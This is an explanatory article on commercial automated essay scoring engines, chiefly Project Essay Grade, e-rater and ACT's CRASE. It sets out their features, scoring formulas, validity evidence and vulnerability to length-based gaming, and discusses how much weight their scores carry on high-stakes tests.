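# Transparency and validity of commercial automated essay scoring systems

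## What essay-scoring engines do and what has to be checked

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to score written answers, usually by predicting the score a trained person would give. Ellis Page, a former high school English teacher, built the first such program, Project Essay Grade, in the 1960s. Commercial versions reached the market in the late 1990s. Testing organizations now use them in college and graduate admission tests, English tests for foreign students, and software that children use to practice writing at school. People in the field call the program an engine and its owner the vendor.

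An engine does not understand an essay as a reader does. Palermo, writing for the company that now owns Project Essay Grade, acknowledges in *A Gentle Introduction to Automated Scoring* that engines do not "read" answers. They match characteristics of the text with the scores that expert raters gave, then use those relations to predict scores for new answers. Most of the doubt about machine scores and most of the defense of them start from this fact. The reason is easiest to see by following one essay through human scoring and then through the engine.

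### One essay, two raters

In the writing section of the ACT, an American college entrance exam, students write an essay in response to a prompt, which is a question or task. Raters trained by the testing company then score the essay against a rubric, a written description of what each score point requires.

Rubrics exist because educated readers, without guidance, judge essays by different criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) describes a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 distinguished people, including academics, lawyers, editors and business executives, to sort student essays by merit, without defining merit. The readers fell into five groups, which cared most about ideas, form, mechanics, wording, and what the researchers called flavor (style, originality and sincerity), respectively. A modern rubric sets the combination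 of qualities in advance. For a top score on the issue essay of the GRE, a graduate admission test, a writer typically needs an insightful position, compelling reasons, clear organization, effective vocabulary with varied sentences, and command of standard written English.

ACT's rubric has four domains (ideas and analysis, development and support, organization, language use), and two raters each score every domain from 1 to 6. According to Wood, Nam and Li's *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (2026), ACT adds the two scores if they match or differ by one point, so a 3 and a 4 make 7. If they differ by more, a third person reads the essay and decides the score. The result, between 2 and 12, is the score of record, which is the official score after all ratings are in and any dispute is resolved. On 5,128 essays, the two raters' scores for ideas and analysis matched 68.0% of the time,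 differed by one point 31.3% of the time, and differed by more 0.6% of the time.

Colleges that place new students by essay have long had their own staff score the essays. The College Board, which sells placement tests, explains in *ACCUPLACER WritePlacer* that two faculty members score each essay, a third may join when they disagree, and the number of essays can become unmanageable at peak registration. Vendors promote scoring engines as faster and cheaper.

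### The same essay in an engine

ACT's engine, CRASE (Constructed Response Automated Scoring Engine), is a useful example because ACT has described each step. According to ACT's *CRASE* page, the engine first makes the spacing and paragraph breaks uniform and produces alternate copies of the essay, such as one with the spelling corrected. It also identifies some responses that it cannot score normally, such as those that are blank or in another language. Testing companies give these responses a condition code instead of an ordinary score.

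Next the engine computes features, which are numbers derived from the text. They range from simple ones, such as average sentence length in words, to more complex measures of vocabulary variety. CRASE uses 39 features by default. Some features count something raters look for, such as spelling mistakes, while others are proxies, Page's idea of a countable stand-in for a quality that the program cannot measure directly.

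A scoring model is the rule that weights the features and turns them into a score. To build one for each domain, Wood and colleagues computed the features of 8,862 essays on 16 prompts and used a statistical procedure to find the rule whose predictions came closest to the human scores. Because the essays came from many prompts, the resulting models are generic, and ACT can apply them to prompts that were not in the training data. The owner of Project Essay Grade instead fits a prompt-specific model for each question, using 1,500 to 2,000 answers that raters have already scored.

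A model can fit quirks of its training essays that other essays don't share, so developers hold back some essays to test it on. Project Essay Grade's developers usually hold back 300, according to Palermo. For CRASE, Wood and colleagues held back all the essays on 11 additional prompts.

The model's raw output is a decimal, for example 3.58943820, and the last step converts it into a score point. Instead of rounding, ACT's researchers set the lowest cut so that the share of predictions that became 1s matched the share of training essays Rater 1 had given a 1, then did the same for each higher score. This method largely ensures that the engine gives roughly as many high and low scores as the rater did, but it takes separate evidence to show that the right essays received them.

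Some engines combine these steps. A neural engine learns its own internal features from scored essays while it learns to predict scores, and nobody has written a list of those features.

### How much the engine's score counts

An engine's score can enter the official score in several ways, so two tests may use equally good engines with very different consequences. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a "check score" arrangement for the GRE, in which one person read each essay and the engine's score was used only to check the human score. The human score stood if the two agreed closely enough; otherwise, a second person read the essay and the two human scores were averaged. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for "contributory" scoring, in which the engine's score counts toward the result. The test-preparation company Inspira Advantage (2026) says the GRE now works this way,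 averaging the human and engine scores when they are close and two human scores when they are not.

Elsewhere, human raters are doing less of the scoring. In October 2022 ACT replaced one of its two raters with CRASE, at first only for international testing. ACT used to promise that every essay would get at least one human review. In April 2026 it made CRASE the sole rater for its National online testing, though according to ACT's validity argument for CRASE confidence scores, the new procedure applies only to selected essays. International, state and district testing still use one human rater alongside the engine. The TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, went further in January 2026. Its owner, ETS, now scores the writing section with an engine and uses human ratings to train and check it, according to *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026).

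### Four engines and their owners

Four engines come up repeatedly in the debate. Their makers all took part in a 2012 comparison of scoring software on about 22,000 essays from six states. Education Week (2012) listed nine participating developers.

| Engine | Owner in 2026 | First use | Main uses now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Essay Grade (PEG) | Measurement Incorporated | 1960s as research, 1990s on test essays | ERB Writing Practice; the owner's automated scoring services |
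| IntelliMetric | Vantage Labs, with its divisions Vantage Learning and McCann Associates | 1998 | MY Access! practice program; McCann's college placement test |
| e-rater | ETS | 1999 | GRE essays, beside a human rater |
| CRASE | ETS, through ACT | 2007 | ACT writing test |

*Ahead of the Curve*, from ERB, the organization behind a school writing program, and Measurement Incorporated's *What We Do* both confirm that PEG is still in use. IntelliMetric and e-rater have competing claims to being first. McCann Associates' *IntelliMetric* page dates its scoring to 1998 and calls it the first commercial success, while ETS Global's *Conversation about AI and the TOEFL iBT Test with Kara McWilliams* dates e-rater to 1999 and calls it the first operational engine for written text. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* still names e-rater.

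CRASE has a new owner. The private equity firm Nexus Capital Management took over ACT in 2024 and converted it from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. ETS (2026) announced on June 30, 2026 that it was buying ACT. Higher Ed Dive reported that the deal was expected to close the next day, and by July 9 Grant Thornton Stax (2026), which advised ETS, described it as a successful transaction. ETS therefore now owns two of the four engines. It promises no disruption to ACT's products in the near term. However, *ETS Acquires ACT, Signaling Potential Changes for College-Admissions Testing* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that ETS's chief executive, Amit Sevak, said ACT can now use ETS's AI capabilities to build, deliver and score tests, so CRASE may change from what ACT's January 2026 report describes.

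One cannot always tell which engine scored an essay. ETS calls the TOEFL engine only its "proprietary AI scoring engine". The College Board's *WritePlacer Scoring Rubric* (2025) states that a machine scores the essay from 1 to 8 but does not name it. Two other engines matter because state tests use them: Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, which also scores the Pearson Test of English, and the engine of Cambium Assessment, a company that supplies tests to states.

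### Reliability, validity and agreement

A score is reliable if a student would get the same result from another rater, on another prompt or on another day. It is valid to the extent that evidence supports how people interpret and use it. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) illustrates the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers would agree on the result, so the marking is reliable, but nobody could judge a pupil's writing from it.

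Palermo calls engines "perfectly reliable" because they give the same answer the same score every time. They do, but this is only one kind of consistency. A student may write a good essay on school uniforms and a poor one on public transport, and scoring each essay consistently does not show which is typical of the student's writing.

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. For essay scoring the construct is writing, and an engine may cover only part of it. As of 2020, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, who worked at ETS, knew of no engine in operational use that specifically measured originality, a quality that one of Diederich's five schools prized.

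Vendors usually report how closely their engine matches human raters. Exact agreement is the share of essays that two scorers give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by one point. Vendors often add the two together, but the total can overstate how well an engine scores. In the ACT sample, Rater 1 gave 39.0% of essays a 4 for ideas and analysis, 32.3% a 3 and 12.6% a 5. A program that ignored the text and gave every essay a 4 would match that rater exactly on 39% of essays and come within a point on nearly 84%. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance.

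Correlation measures whether two scorers rank essays alike, with 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for no relation. It does not show whether one scorer is harsher than the other. An engine that scored every essay one point below the rater would have a correlation of 1 and zero exact agreement.

### Three kinds of evidence

Agreement with raters is the easiest evidence to collect, and it makes up most of what vendors publish for most engines. It shows only how well an engine imitates raters, which is all the engine was trained to do. If raters score long essays too generously, an engine that imitates them accurately will too. Palermo accepts this but defends the engines, arguing that they emphasize surface features only to the extent that people value them. Agreement on ordinary essays also doesn't show how well an engine scores unusual ones. ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing* page reports that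 when ETS researchers compared essays by people and AI systems on GRE tasks, e-rater scored the AI essays higher than trained raters did.

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing the engine's scores with other measures of writing, such as essays on other topics, course grades, or a different test. Palermo cites a study in which PEG scores identified sixth graders at risk of failing a state writing test. A school learns more from this than from a match with two raters on one essay, because the state test was a separate occasion. The evidence is not conclusive, because both measures may reward the same superficial things.

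The remaining kind of knowledge is how the engine produces the score: which features it uses, how it weights them, and what text it was trained on. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani hold that scores on high-stakes tests must be valid, fair and "defensible", meaning that someone can explain reasonably clearly why a test-taker received a particular score. People can see how much each feature contributed when the score is a simple weighted sum, but not with many of the more complex models that predict better.

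Palermo answers the "black box" complaint by arguing that human raters are opaque too, and apply a published rubric in their own ways. This is a fair point about any single rater, but raters err separately, so a second one is a useful check. A flaw in an engine affects every essay that triggers it, and running the engine again repeats the mistake.

### When a wrong score matters

A test is high-stakes when its result has serious consequences, such as deciding admission to a university, a license to work, promotion to the next grade, or a school's public rating. Several of these engines are used on such tests. Schwartz reports that about 1.38 million students take the ACT and that 17 states use it as an official state assessment. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report automated scoring on licensing tests, including ETS's Praxis exams, which 46 states use to test teachers.

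The same engine is also used in classrooms, where scoring errors matter less. A student who uses PEG Writing, the practice version of Project Essay Grade, gets a score and comments within moments, then revises and tries again. If the score is a point too low, the next draft or the teacher will probably correct it. A graduation test has neither safeguard. Suppose a state used a scale like ACT's and set the pass mark between 3 and 4. Trained raters differ by one point on almost a third of essays, and since 3 and 4 are by far the most common scores, in many of those cases one rater would pass the student and the other would fail them. An engine as good as a trained rater would have the same problem, and if it were the only rater, there would be no second score to reveal the disagreement.

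Stakes also change how people write. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a "cat-and-mouse game" in which test-takers look for weaknesses and developers fix them. They call it especially rampant in standardized testing and give it as one reason such tests often keep a human rater.

There is still a case for using engines on these tests. Hand scoring is slow and expensive, and Palermo argues that its cost keeps essays off state tests and leaves students with multiple-choice questions, which measure less. A testing official may be choosing between a machine-scored essay and no essay. But evidence that would satisfy a teacher choosing practice software, such as good average agreement with raters, is not enough for a graduation test. The official needs to know how the engine performs near the pass mark, for each group of students, and on essays unlike those it was trained on. The official also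 needs to know who will read an essay when a student disputes the score.

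## Finding out what the engine counts: Project Essay Grade

Anyone judging an engine can start by listing what it counts and asking which quality of writing each count is meant to measure. Project Essay Grade is a good engine to practice on because Page published the first version's full list of counts and their weights in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), so outsiders can still check his arithmetic.

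### Trins and proxes

Page called a quality that matters to a human judge a trin, from "intrinsic", and its countable stand-in a prox, from "approximation". His example of a trin was aptness of word choice, which a computer of the 1960s could not measure. As its prox he suggested the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by checking each word against a list of common ones. A student can raise this proportion without choosing words aptly, for example by putting "plethora" and "utilize" in every paragraph.

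Page distinguished "rating simulation", reproducing the judges' scores by any method that works, from "master analysis", measuring the true qualities of the essay, and he openly put his early effort into simulation. He thought this made his job much easier than machine translation, which was going badly at the time, because a translator has to account for every nuance of a text, while a grading program can do well on a fraction of it. He acknowledged that his own programs largely ignored word order.

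### The 1960s study

Page's team began with 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. At least four teachers independently rated the overall quality of each essay, and those ratings served as the trin. The researchers then guessed which countable features might go with a high rating and kept the ones they could program. That left 30 proxes, some obvious, like spelling errors, and some odd, like the number of dashes or the presence of a title. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program counted the proxes sentence by sentence.

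The last step was to fit a scoring model to the teachers' scores, by a procedure called multiple regression. The model is an equation of this form:

predicted score = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₃₀z₃₀

Each z is one prox, expressed as the number of standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) by which the essay is above or below the average essay. Each β is the weight of that prox, and the predicted score is also in standard deviations. With some of the larger weights filled in, Page's equation begins:

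predicted score = 0.32 × essay length + 0.30 × variation in word length − 0.13 × spelling errors + 0.12 × average word length + …

An essay that is one standard deviation longer than average, and average in every other respect, is predicted to score 0.32 standard deviations above the mean.

The correlation between the predicted scores and the teachers' scores, known as the multiple correlation, was .71. Its square is about .50, which means that the equation accounted for half of the variation in the teachers' scores. Page's students had each written two essays about a month apart, and the second set also gave .71. These were the proxes that had the strongest correlations with the teachers' scores:

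| Prox | Correlation with teachers' scores | Weight in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Common words | −.48 | −.07 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 |
| Essay length in words | .32 | .32 |
| Prepositions | .25 | .10 |
| Apostrophes | −.23 | −.06 |
| Dashes | .22 | .10 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |

### What a weight means

A weight is the change in the predicted score when one prox rises by a standard deviation and the other 29 stay the same. It doesn't measure how much the teachers cared about something, though people often read it that way. Common words had the third-strongest correlation in the study but a weight close to zero, probably because essays full of common words also have short words, so the word-length proxes had already supplied most of the same information. Exclamation marks had a slightly negative correlation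 with the scores (−.05) and a positive weight (.09), which doesn't mean that teachers liked them. Weights aren't advice to writers either. The regression shows that longer essays tended to get higher scores, but not that adding words improves an essay.

The table also allows a check that few later engines permit. In a regression of this kind, multiplying each prox's correlation by its weight and adding up the products gives the square of the multiple correlation. Page's 30 products add up to .504, which gives a multiple correlation of .71, so his figures are complete and consistent. The products also show roughly how much each prox contributed to the prediction. Essay length and the two word-length proxes supply about .32 of the .50, or nearly two-thirds, though this fraction is only a guide because overlapping proxes can share the credit in other ways. The question of whether length explains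 too much of a score also applies to newer engines.

Page transformed his counts "in a number of simple ways" before the regression but did not list the transformations, which leaves one gap for anyone who wants to rebuild the program. He did offer the programs to other researchers.

### Scoring new essays

The .71 overstates the program's accuracy, because Page calculated it on the same essays he had used to set the weights. He therefore ran a harder test, fitting the weights on 138 essays and scoring 138 others by different students. He printed the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the computer) under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" and called the five indistinguishable for practical purposes. The computer, Judge C, had an average correlation of .50 with the teachers, who averaged .55 with one another, so it was a believable but slightly weak fifth marker. Its correlation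 with the four teachers' average, calculated from the same figures, was about .62, which is the fairer number to compare with .71.

Page also wanted to answer people who said a computer might grade mechanics but would fail to judge originality. In 1966, 32 Connecticut English teachers rated 256 essays on ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 proxes predicted the creativity ratings (.71) about as well as the mechanics ratings (.69).

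Page took this as a success, but his counts may have predicted the creativity ratings without measuring creativity. Nothing on his list is a plausible measure of it. In his chapter of Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003), Page reported that ratings of different traits correlate highly, because many judges form one overall opinion of an essay. If a teacher who likes an essay rates it high on everything, counts that predict the teacher's overall opinion will also predict the creativity rating.

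### The revival and the Praxis trial

PEG went into what Page called "sleep mode" in the 1970s because few students had access to a computer and someone had to punch every essay onto cards. He took it up again once personal computers had spread, starting with essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what students know. High school seniors had written about whether a city should spend its recreation money on abandoned railroad tracks or an old warehouse. Rudner and Gagne (2001) report in *An Overview of Three Approaches to Scoring Written Essays by Computer* that, using 20 variables, PEG reached multiple correlations as high as .87.

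ETS then commissioned a blind trial on essays from its Praxis tests for teachers. It supplied 1,314 essays, and Page's team used 1,014 of them to tune the program. Six judges had rated each of the other 300, and ETS withheld those ratings until the program had scored the essays. *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995) reported that PEG's scores correlated at about .88 with the average of the six judges' ratings, a higher correlation than panels of two or three judges achieved. PEG's correlation with a single judge averaged .74, while the judges' correlations with each other averaged .65.

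PEG agrees with a judge better than another judge does because it learned from the ratings of many judges, whose individual quirks largely cancel out. Its predictions are therefore close to the consensus, while a second judge's ratings reflect that judge's own quirks. This advantage is useful to a testing company, but it is not a sign that the program reads better than a person.

The Praxis essays covered 72 topics, and PEG did not need a separate model for each. Timothy Keith, a psychologist who did validity research on PEG, applied the formula from the seniors' national assessment to GRE essays, and the resulting scores correlated at .80 with the judges' ratings. This suggests that PEG had found something general about writing, but also that the formula had little to do with whether an essay answered its question. Rudner and Gagne pointed out that a well-written essay about baking a cake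 could score well if PEG were grading essays on the causes of the American Civil War.

### Three objections and Page's replies

In *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading*, Page and Petersen (1995) classified the objections to machine scoring as humanist, defensive or construct. Page returned to them in his 2003 chapter.

The humanist objection is that a computer does not understand or appreciate an essay, so its judgments should carry no weight. Page replied with a version of Alan Turing's test, in which a questioner passes notes under two doors and tries to tell which one hides a computer. In Page's version, we pass essays under seven doors, with human raters behind six and a computer behind the other, and get scores back. Page wrote that on the Praxis essays we could pick out the computer only because it agreed best with the others. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013)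 later opened its statement against machine scoring with a student's comment that a computer could not measure reasoning, good sense or the adequacy of evidence.

This test is much easier to pass than Turing's, because Turing's questioner could ask anything, while Page's only receives scores for ordinary essays. A questioner who could shuffle the sentences of a good essay and resubmit it would have identified the 1967 program at once, because none of its 30 counts depends on sentence order.

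The defensive objection is that students may write playful or hostile essays to fool the program. Page conceded that his Praxis research covered only good-faith essays by motivated people. He proposed that the program flag odd essays for a person to read, but acknowledged that nobody had shown PEG could do this comprehensively. By 1995, a student named Nicolas Wright had told Viadero that PEG gave a high score to his essay about the danger of rabid aardvarks and of tsunamis in swimming pools. Page also argued that most high-stakes tests had at least one human reader. That was a reasonable answer in 2003, but it does not apply when an engine is the only scorer, as on the TOEFL and for some ACT essays.

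The construct objection is that the engine counts proxes, which are measurable correlates of writing quality, instead of trins, the intrinsic qualities themselves. Page responded by asking how anyone knows that a human judge is qualified. Testing companies correlate each judge's scores with those of the other judges and do not invite back those who correlate poorly. Page argued that the computer would meet this standard.

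Page's reply is a good answer to anyone who certifies human raters by agreement alone. But a company that checks human raters this way already knows that they have read the essays, and two teachers who agree have probably noticed some of the same strengths. An engine's agreement with teachers cannot show whether it responded to those strengths or to the long words that usually accompany them.

Keith's chapter in the same book has more direct evidence. PEG's scores on the Praxis essays correlated at .47 with the candidates' multiple-choice writing scores, .39 with reading and .30 with mathematics, the order one would expect from a measure of writing. The human judges' scores correlated with the writing test at .45. PEG therefore matched an outside measure as well as the judges did, although a multiple-choice test can show little about how well a candidate argues.

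### What happens when writers aim at a proxy

All these correlations come from writers who did not know what the program was counting. Long words go with good scores because people who have read and written a lot tend to have a large vocabulary, more to say and better control of an argument, and teachers give them high marks. A weak writer can use longer words on a coach's advice without gaining the other abilities. Once enough students do this, word length indicates who had a coach, and a model fitted to uncoached essays will score the coached ones too high.

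Students scored by Page's 1967 equation would have an incentive to raise the counts it uses. A student who increased both essay length and variation in word length by one standard deviation, and left the other counts unchanged, would gain 0.62 standard deviations in predicted score without thinking any harder about the topic.

Carl Bereiter, an education researcher in Toronto, gave Viadero an older example. Early researchers on the SAT, the college entrance exam, found that questions on contemporary world knowledge predicted college success better than anything else. The researchers never used these questions because colleges disliked the suggestion that students could pick up the answers from newspapers instead of studying.

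Page had two answers. The first was that typical PEG models included 30 to 40 variables, too many to coach at once, and that anyone who mastered them all would probably be a good writer. This is true, but a student does not need to master them all. A few proxes accounted for most of the predictive power of the 1967 equation, and a coach would start with those.

When Viadero raised the concern that teachers would coach students to write longer essays rather than better ones, Page and his colleagues also replied that teachers would not know which variables the computer measured, because the team did not plan to disclose them. Page said that test-preparation companies would be left with advice like "stay on the subject". None of the 30 proxes he had published in 1967 measures whether an essay stays on its subject.

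Secrecy makes coaching harder, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the engine scores long essays too generously. It is imperfect protection when students can practice with the software, because they can change a draft and see how the score changes.

### From a public list to a private one

In 2001, Rudner and Gagne wrote that outsiders knew neither the variables in PEG's models nor their weights, and that the same was true of e-rater and the Intelligent Essay Assessor. Page's 2003 chapter mentions parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, and various dictionaries, but it has no list of variables comparable to the one from 1967. In their introduction to the same book, Shermis and Burstein acknowledged that explanations of why such engines work were rudimentary and subject to "trade secrets".

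Measurement Incorporated bought PEG in 2003. Its most candid account of what changed afterward is Bunch, Davis and colleagues' *White Paper* (2017). The engine had grown to more than 300 features, and they concede that as its accuracy improved, its scores became harder to explain. They attribute the growth to a race among vendors to raise quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. (They also give Page's study 276 essays and 31 proxes. Page's own paper has 272 and 30, a slip that anyone can spot because the original is public.)

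The complexity caused trouble in classrooms, where a student could follow the program's advice, revise the essay and see the score fall. For the August 2017 release, the company built new classroom models from a smaller set of features that teachers can explain, such as transitional words and misspellings. It also constrained the models so that more of a good feature, or less of a bad one, always raises the score, up to a ceiling for each aspect of writing. These changes make the scoring more transparent, but they also reward students for improving the proxies even when the writing gets no better. Below the ceiling, a student who scatters "however" and "therefore" through an essay will gain points whether or not the ideas connect.

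Bunch and colleagues describe these constraints only for the classroom version. Large tests use separate, prompt-specific models, and Palermo mentions "hundreds of linguistic features" in describing how the company trains the engine. He adds that modern models rarely contain simple relations a student could work out and manipulate, which also makes them hard to audit. The test models are therefore harder to explain than the classroom version, which is used for practice, where a wrong score does the least harm. According to Measurement Incorporated's *The Engine Driving Automated Essay Scoring* (2017), PEG had produced more than fifteen million scores for state and other tests since 2015.

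None of these accounts lists all the features or gives their weights. MI Write's *How are Student Essays Scored?*, a help page for the company's current classroom product, describes a newer tool that uses generative AI to write advice alongside the existing trait scores. ERB's *How the AI-Driven PEG Scoring Algorithm Can Improve Student Writing* tells schools that PEG measures "writing characteristics like fluency and grammar". Shermis and Burstein's introduction also gives fluency and grammar as its examples of trins.

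## Reading a published scoring formula: e-rater

While the list of PEG's counts was disappearing from public view, two developers of ETS's e-rater, Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein, published definitions of a new version's features and the arithmetic that turns them into a score. Readers can use their formula to follow an essay through a commercial engine and see what each feature rewards, though not to recalculate a 2026 score, because ETS has since changed the engine.

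### From sixty features to ten

The first e-rater worked much as PEG did. It had more than 60 features to draw on, according to Attali and Burstein (2006) in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. For each prompt, ETS ran a stepwise regression, which picks the feature that best predicts the human scores, then keeps adding the one that improves the prediction most until further features add little. The model usually kept 8 to 12 features. Each new prompt needed at least 500 scored essays, according to Attali and Burstein (2004) in *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0*.

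When dozens of features overlap, small chance differences in the training essays determine which ones enter the formula. A feature could raise scores on one prompt, lower them on another and have no effect on a third. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005) gives the number of auxiliary subjunctives as an example of a feature counted by the first version of e-rater. It also notes that a student who wrote the same way on two prompts might get different scores, although the raters used one rubric for both.

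Version 2 uses the same short list of features in every model. Because the list no longer changes, a person can set the weights instead of fitting them by regression, and one generic model can score essays on all of a test's prompts.

The 2004 version of e-rater had 12 features, including essay length, while the 2006 version has ten and leaves out essay length. The 2006 paper uses "organization" for what the 2004 paper calls "development", and uses "development" for something else. The definitions below are from the 2006 paper.

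### What the ten features measure

Four features are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style, taken from Criterion, ETS's practice program for student writers. To find errors, ETS counted pairs of neighboring words and parts of speech in a large body of edited text. The engine flags pairs in a student's essay that are much rarer in the edited text than expected. These are usually mistakes, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, but an unusual phrase could also be flagged. Style covers repetitious words, passive sentences, and very long or very short sentences.

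The formula for each of the four is:

error feature = log((errors + 1) / words)

Dividing by the number of words accounts for longer essays containing more mistakes. The logarithm brings the few essays with very high error rates closer to the rest. The 1 is added because many essays have no errors of a given type, and zero has no logarithm.

The next two features depend on a program that labels stretches of the essay as introductory material, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. ETS trained it on essays that people had labeled. Organization measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model, which has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A fourth main point does not improve this measure. Development is the average length of the labeled stretches, which the developers call discourse elements.

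Two features concern words in general. Vocabulary level is based on an index of how common each word is in English, and word length is the average number of letters per word, as in Page's program.

The last two features compare the essay's words with those in essays that raters have already scored on the same prompt. The engine pools the training essays at each score point, from 1 to 6, and gives every word a weight in each pool:

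weight of a word at a score point = (its frequency at that score point / frequency of the commonest word there) × log(all training essays / training essays containing the word)

It weights the words of the new essay the same way, using the essay's own word frequencies in the first part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ETS has 500 training essays about school uniforms. If all 500 contain "uniforms", the second part is log(500/500), or zero, so the word has zero weight however often a student uses it. If 25 contain "conformity", the second part is log(500/25), about 3.0 in natural logarithms. If a student uses "conformity" twice and the most common word in the essay appears ten times, the weight of "conformity" is 0.2 × 3.0, or 0.6.

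The engine now has one list of word weights for the essay and six for the score points. It measures how alike two lists are by their cosine:

cosine = sum of (essay weight × score-point weight) over all words / (size of essay's list × size of score point's list)

The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 0 when the lists share no weighted words and 1 when their proportions are identical. One feature is the score point with the highest cosine, so an essay whose words most resemble those of the 4s gets a 4 on this feature. The other is the cosine with the top-scoring essays. Both features depend on which words a student uses and how often, but not on their order, so neither can distinguish a claim from its denial.

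These definitions are clear enough to check against the averages that Attali and Burstein report for each feature, and two of the ten do not fit. The average for development is between 3 and 4, but in 2004 the average element was 47 words long, so the later figure is probably a logarithm of the length, which the definition does not mention. The average for style is below 1, with a standard deviation below 0.1, so it looks like a plain proportion rather than the logarithm the text describes. Someone rebuilding the engine from the written definitions would probably get both features slightly wrong.

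### From ten features to one score

The engine standardizes each feature, as Page did, and takes a weighted average:

W = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

Each z is a standardized feature and each w its share of the total weight, so the shares add up to 100%. The last step rescales W so that the engine's scores have the same average and spread as those of a single human rater on the training essays:

score = rater's average + rater's standard deviation × (W − average W) / standard deviation of W

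The following example shows the whole calculation with invented numbers, though the weights roughly follow the published pattern. A student writes 300 words and makes two grammar errors, so the grammar feature is log(3/300), or −4.61. The engine reverses the sign so that higher values mean better writing, which gives 4.61. If the mean for this feature is 5.01 and the standard deviation is 0.80, the standardized value is (4.61 − 5.01) / 0.80, or −0.50. The other nine features go through the same steps.

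| Feature | What the engine finds | Standardized value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2 errors | −0.50 | 8% | −0.040 |
| Usage | 0 errors | +0.50 | 8% | +0.040 |
| Mechanics | 5 errors | +0.25 | 8% | +0.020 |
| Style | 8 comments | +1.00 | 6% | +0.060 |
| Organization | 6 of 8 expected elements | +0.50 | 26% | +0.130 |
| Development | 50 words per element | −0.50 | 16% | −0.080 |
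| Vocabulary level | slightly rarer words than average | +0.50 | 7% | +0.035 |
| Word length | 4.7 letters | +0.50 | 6% | +0.030 |
| Most similar score point | 4 | 0.00 | 8% | 0.000 |
| Similarity to top essays | cosine of 0.20 | +1.00 | 7% | +0.070 |

The products add up to 0.265. If W averages zero across the training essays with a standard deviation of 0.53, this essay is half a standard deviation above average. If a rater's scores average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.3, the essay's score is 3.6 + 1.3 × 0.5, or 4.25, which rounds to 4.

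A student could reasonably ask for an explanation like this table. It shows that short sections lowered this essay's score, having most of the expected parts raised it by more, and five mechanical errors barely affected it.

Regression scores bunch toward the middle of the scale because a cautious prediction is seldom far wrong. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that these bunched scores generally agree better with raters than scores rescaled to match a rater's spread. They chose to rescale anyway because they wanted an engine that serves as a second rater to use the ends of the scale as much as a person does.

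Rounding the decimal score also involves a decision. In 2004 Attali and Burstein described a search for the cut points between scores that gave 80% of the weight to overall exact agreement and 20% to agreement at the score point where it was lowest. ACT's method for CRASE, which matches the share of essays at each score, could round the same decimal to a different score.

### Where length gets in

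The developers removed essay length from the feature list and took what they called "great care" to make the other features relatively independent of it, but the formulas show that length still affects the score.

One way is through the 1 in the error formula. If neither essay has a grammar error, an essay of 100 words gets a rate of 1/100 and an essay of 400 words gets 1/400. In natural logarithms the gap is 1.39, more than one standard deviation of the grammar, usage or mechanics feature in the published data. With the invented figures above and a standard deviation of 0.80 for each of those three features, the gap would change the score by about one full point. This is defensible, since 400 clean words are better evidence that a student controls grammar than 100 are. But a reader who sees only the label "grammar" would not guess that two essays without a grammar error can get different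 grammar values.

Organization and development make essay length count for much more. Organization depends on the number of elements in the essay and development on their average length, and multiplying the two quantities gives the number of words. The essay in the example has 6 elements of 50 words each, or 300 words. If the student adds 20 words of padding to each element, nothing else changes, and 20 words is one standard deviation, the development value rises from −0.50 to +0.50, W rises by 0.16, and the score goes from 4.25 to 4.64, a 5 after ordinary rounding.

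Longer elements often contain more explanation, so development is a decent proxy when writers aren't trying to increase it. But the feature cannot distinguish an added reason from an added repetition.

### Do the exact weights matter?

Attali and Burstein fitted models to more than 25,000 essays on 64 prompts. The essays came from Criterion users in grades 6 to 12, the TOEFL, and the GMAT, a business school admission test whose writers either argued a position on an issue or criticized a flawed argument. Organization and development generally had the highest weights. Organization alone made up 33% of the total weight in seventh grade and 23% on the GMAT argument task. The two prompt-vocabulary features together averaged 15%. Even on the argument task, where one would expect content to matter most, the other eight features made up more than 70%.

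The developers took this to mean that once an engine measures structure well, the specific words add little. It could equally mean that counting words is a weak way to measure content. Their results don't show which explanation is right, because the engine has no other measure of content to compare with word counts.

They then tried four ways of setting the weights: a separate model for each prompt, a generic model with all ten features for each testing program, a generic model without the two prompt-vocabulary features, and one fixed set of weights for every program. They fitted the models to the first rater's scores and measured agreement with the second rater by plain kappa, which gives no credit for near misses. On the sixth-grade essays, the four models had kappas of .31, .30, .30 and .33, while the two raters' kappa with each other was below .30. On the GMAT argument essays, the models'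 kappas were .32, .32, .31 and .32, and the raters agreed better with each other than with the engine.

The fixed weights did about as well as the fitted ones. Overlap among the features probably explains most of this, since an essay that loses credit when one weight shrinks tends to regain it through a related feature. The practical gain for a testing program is large because a generic model applies the same standard to every prompt, and the version without prompt vocabulary can score a new prompt with no training essays.

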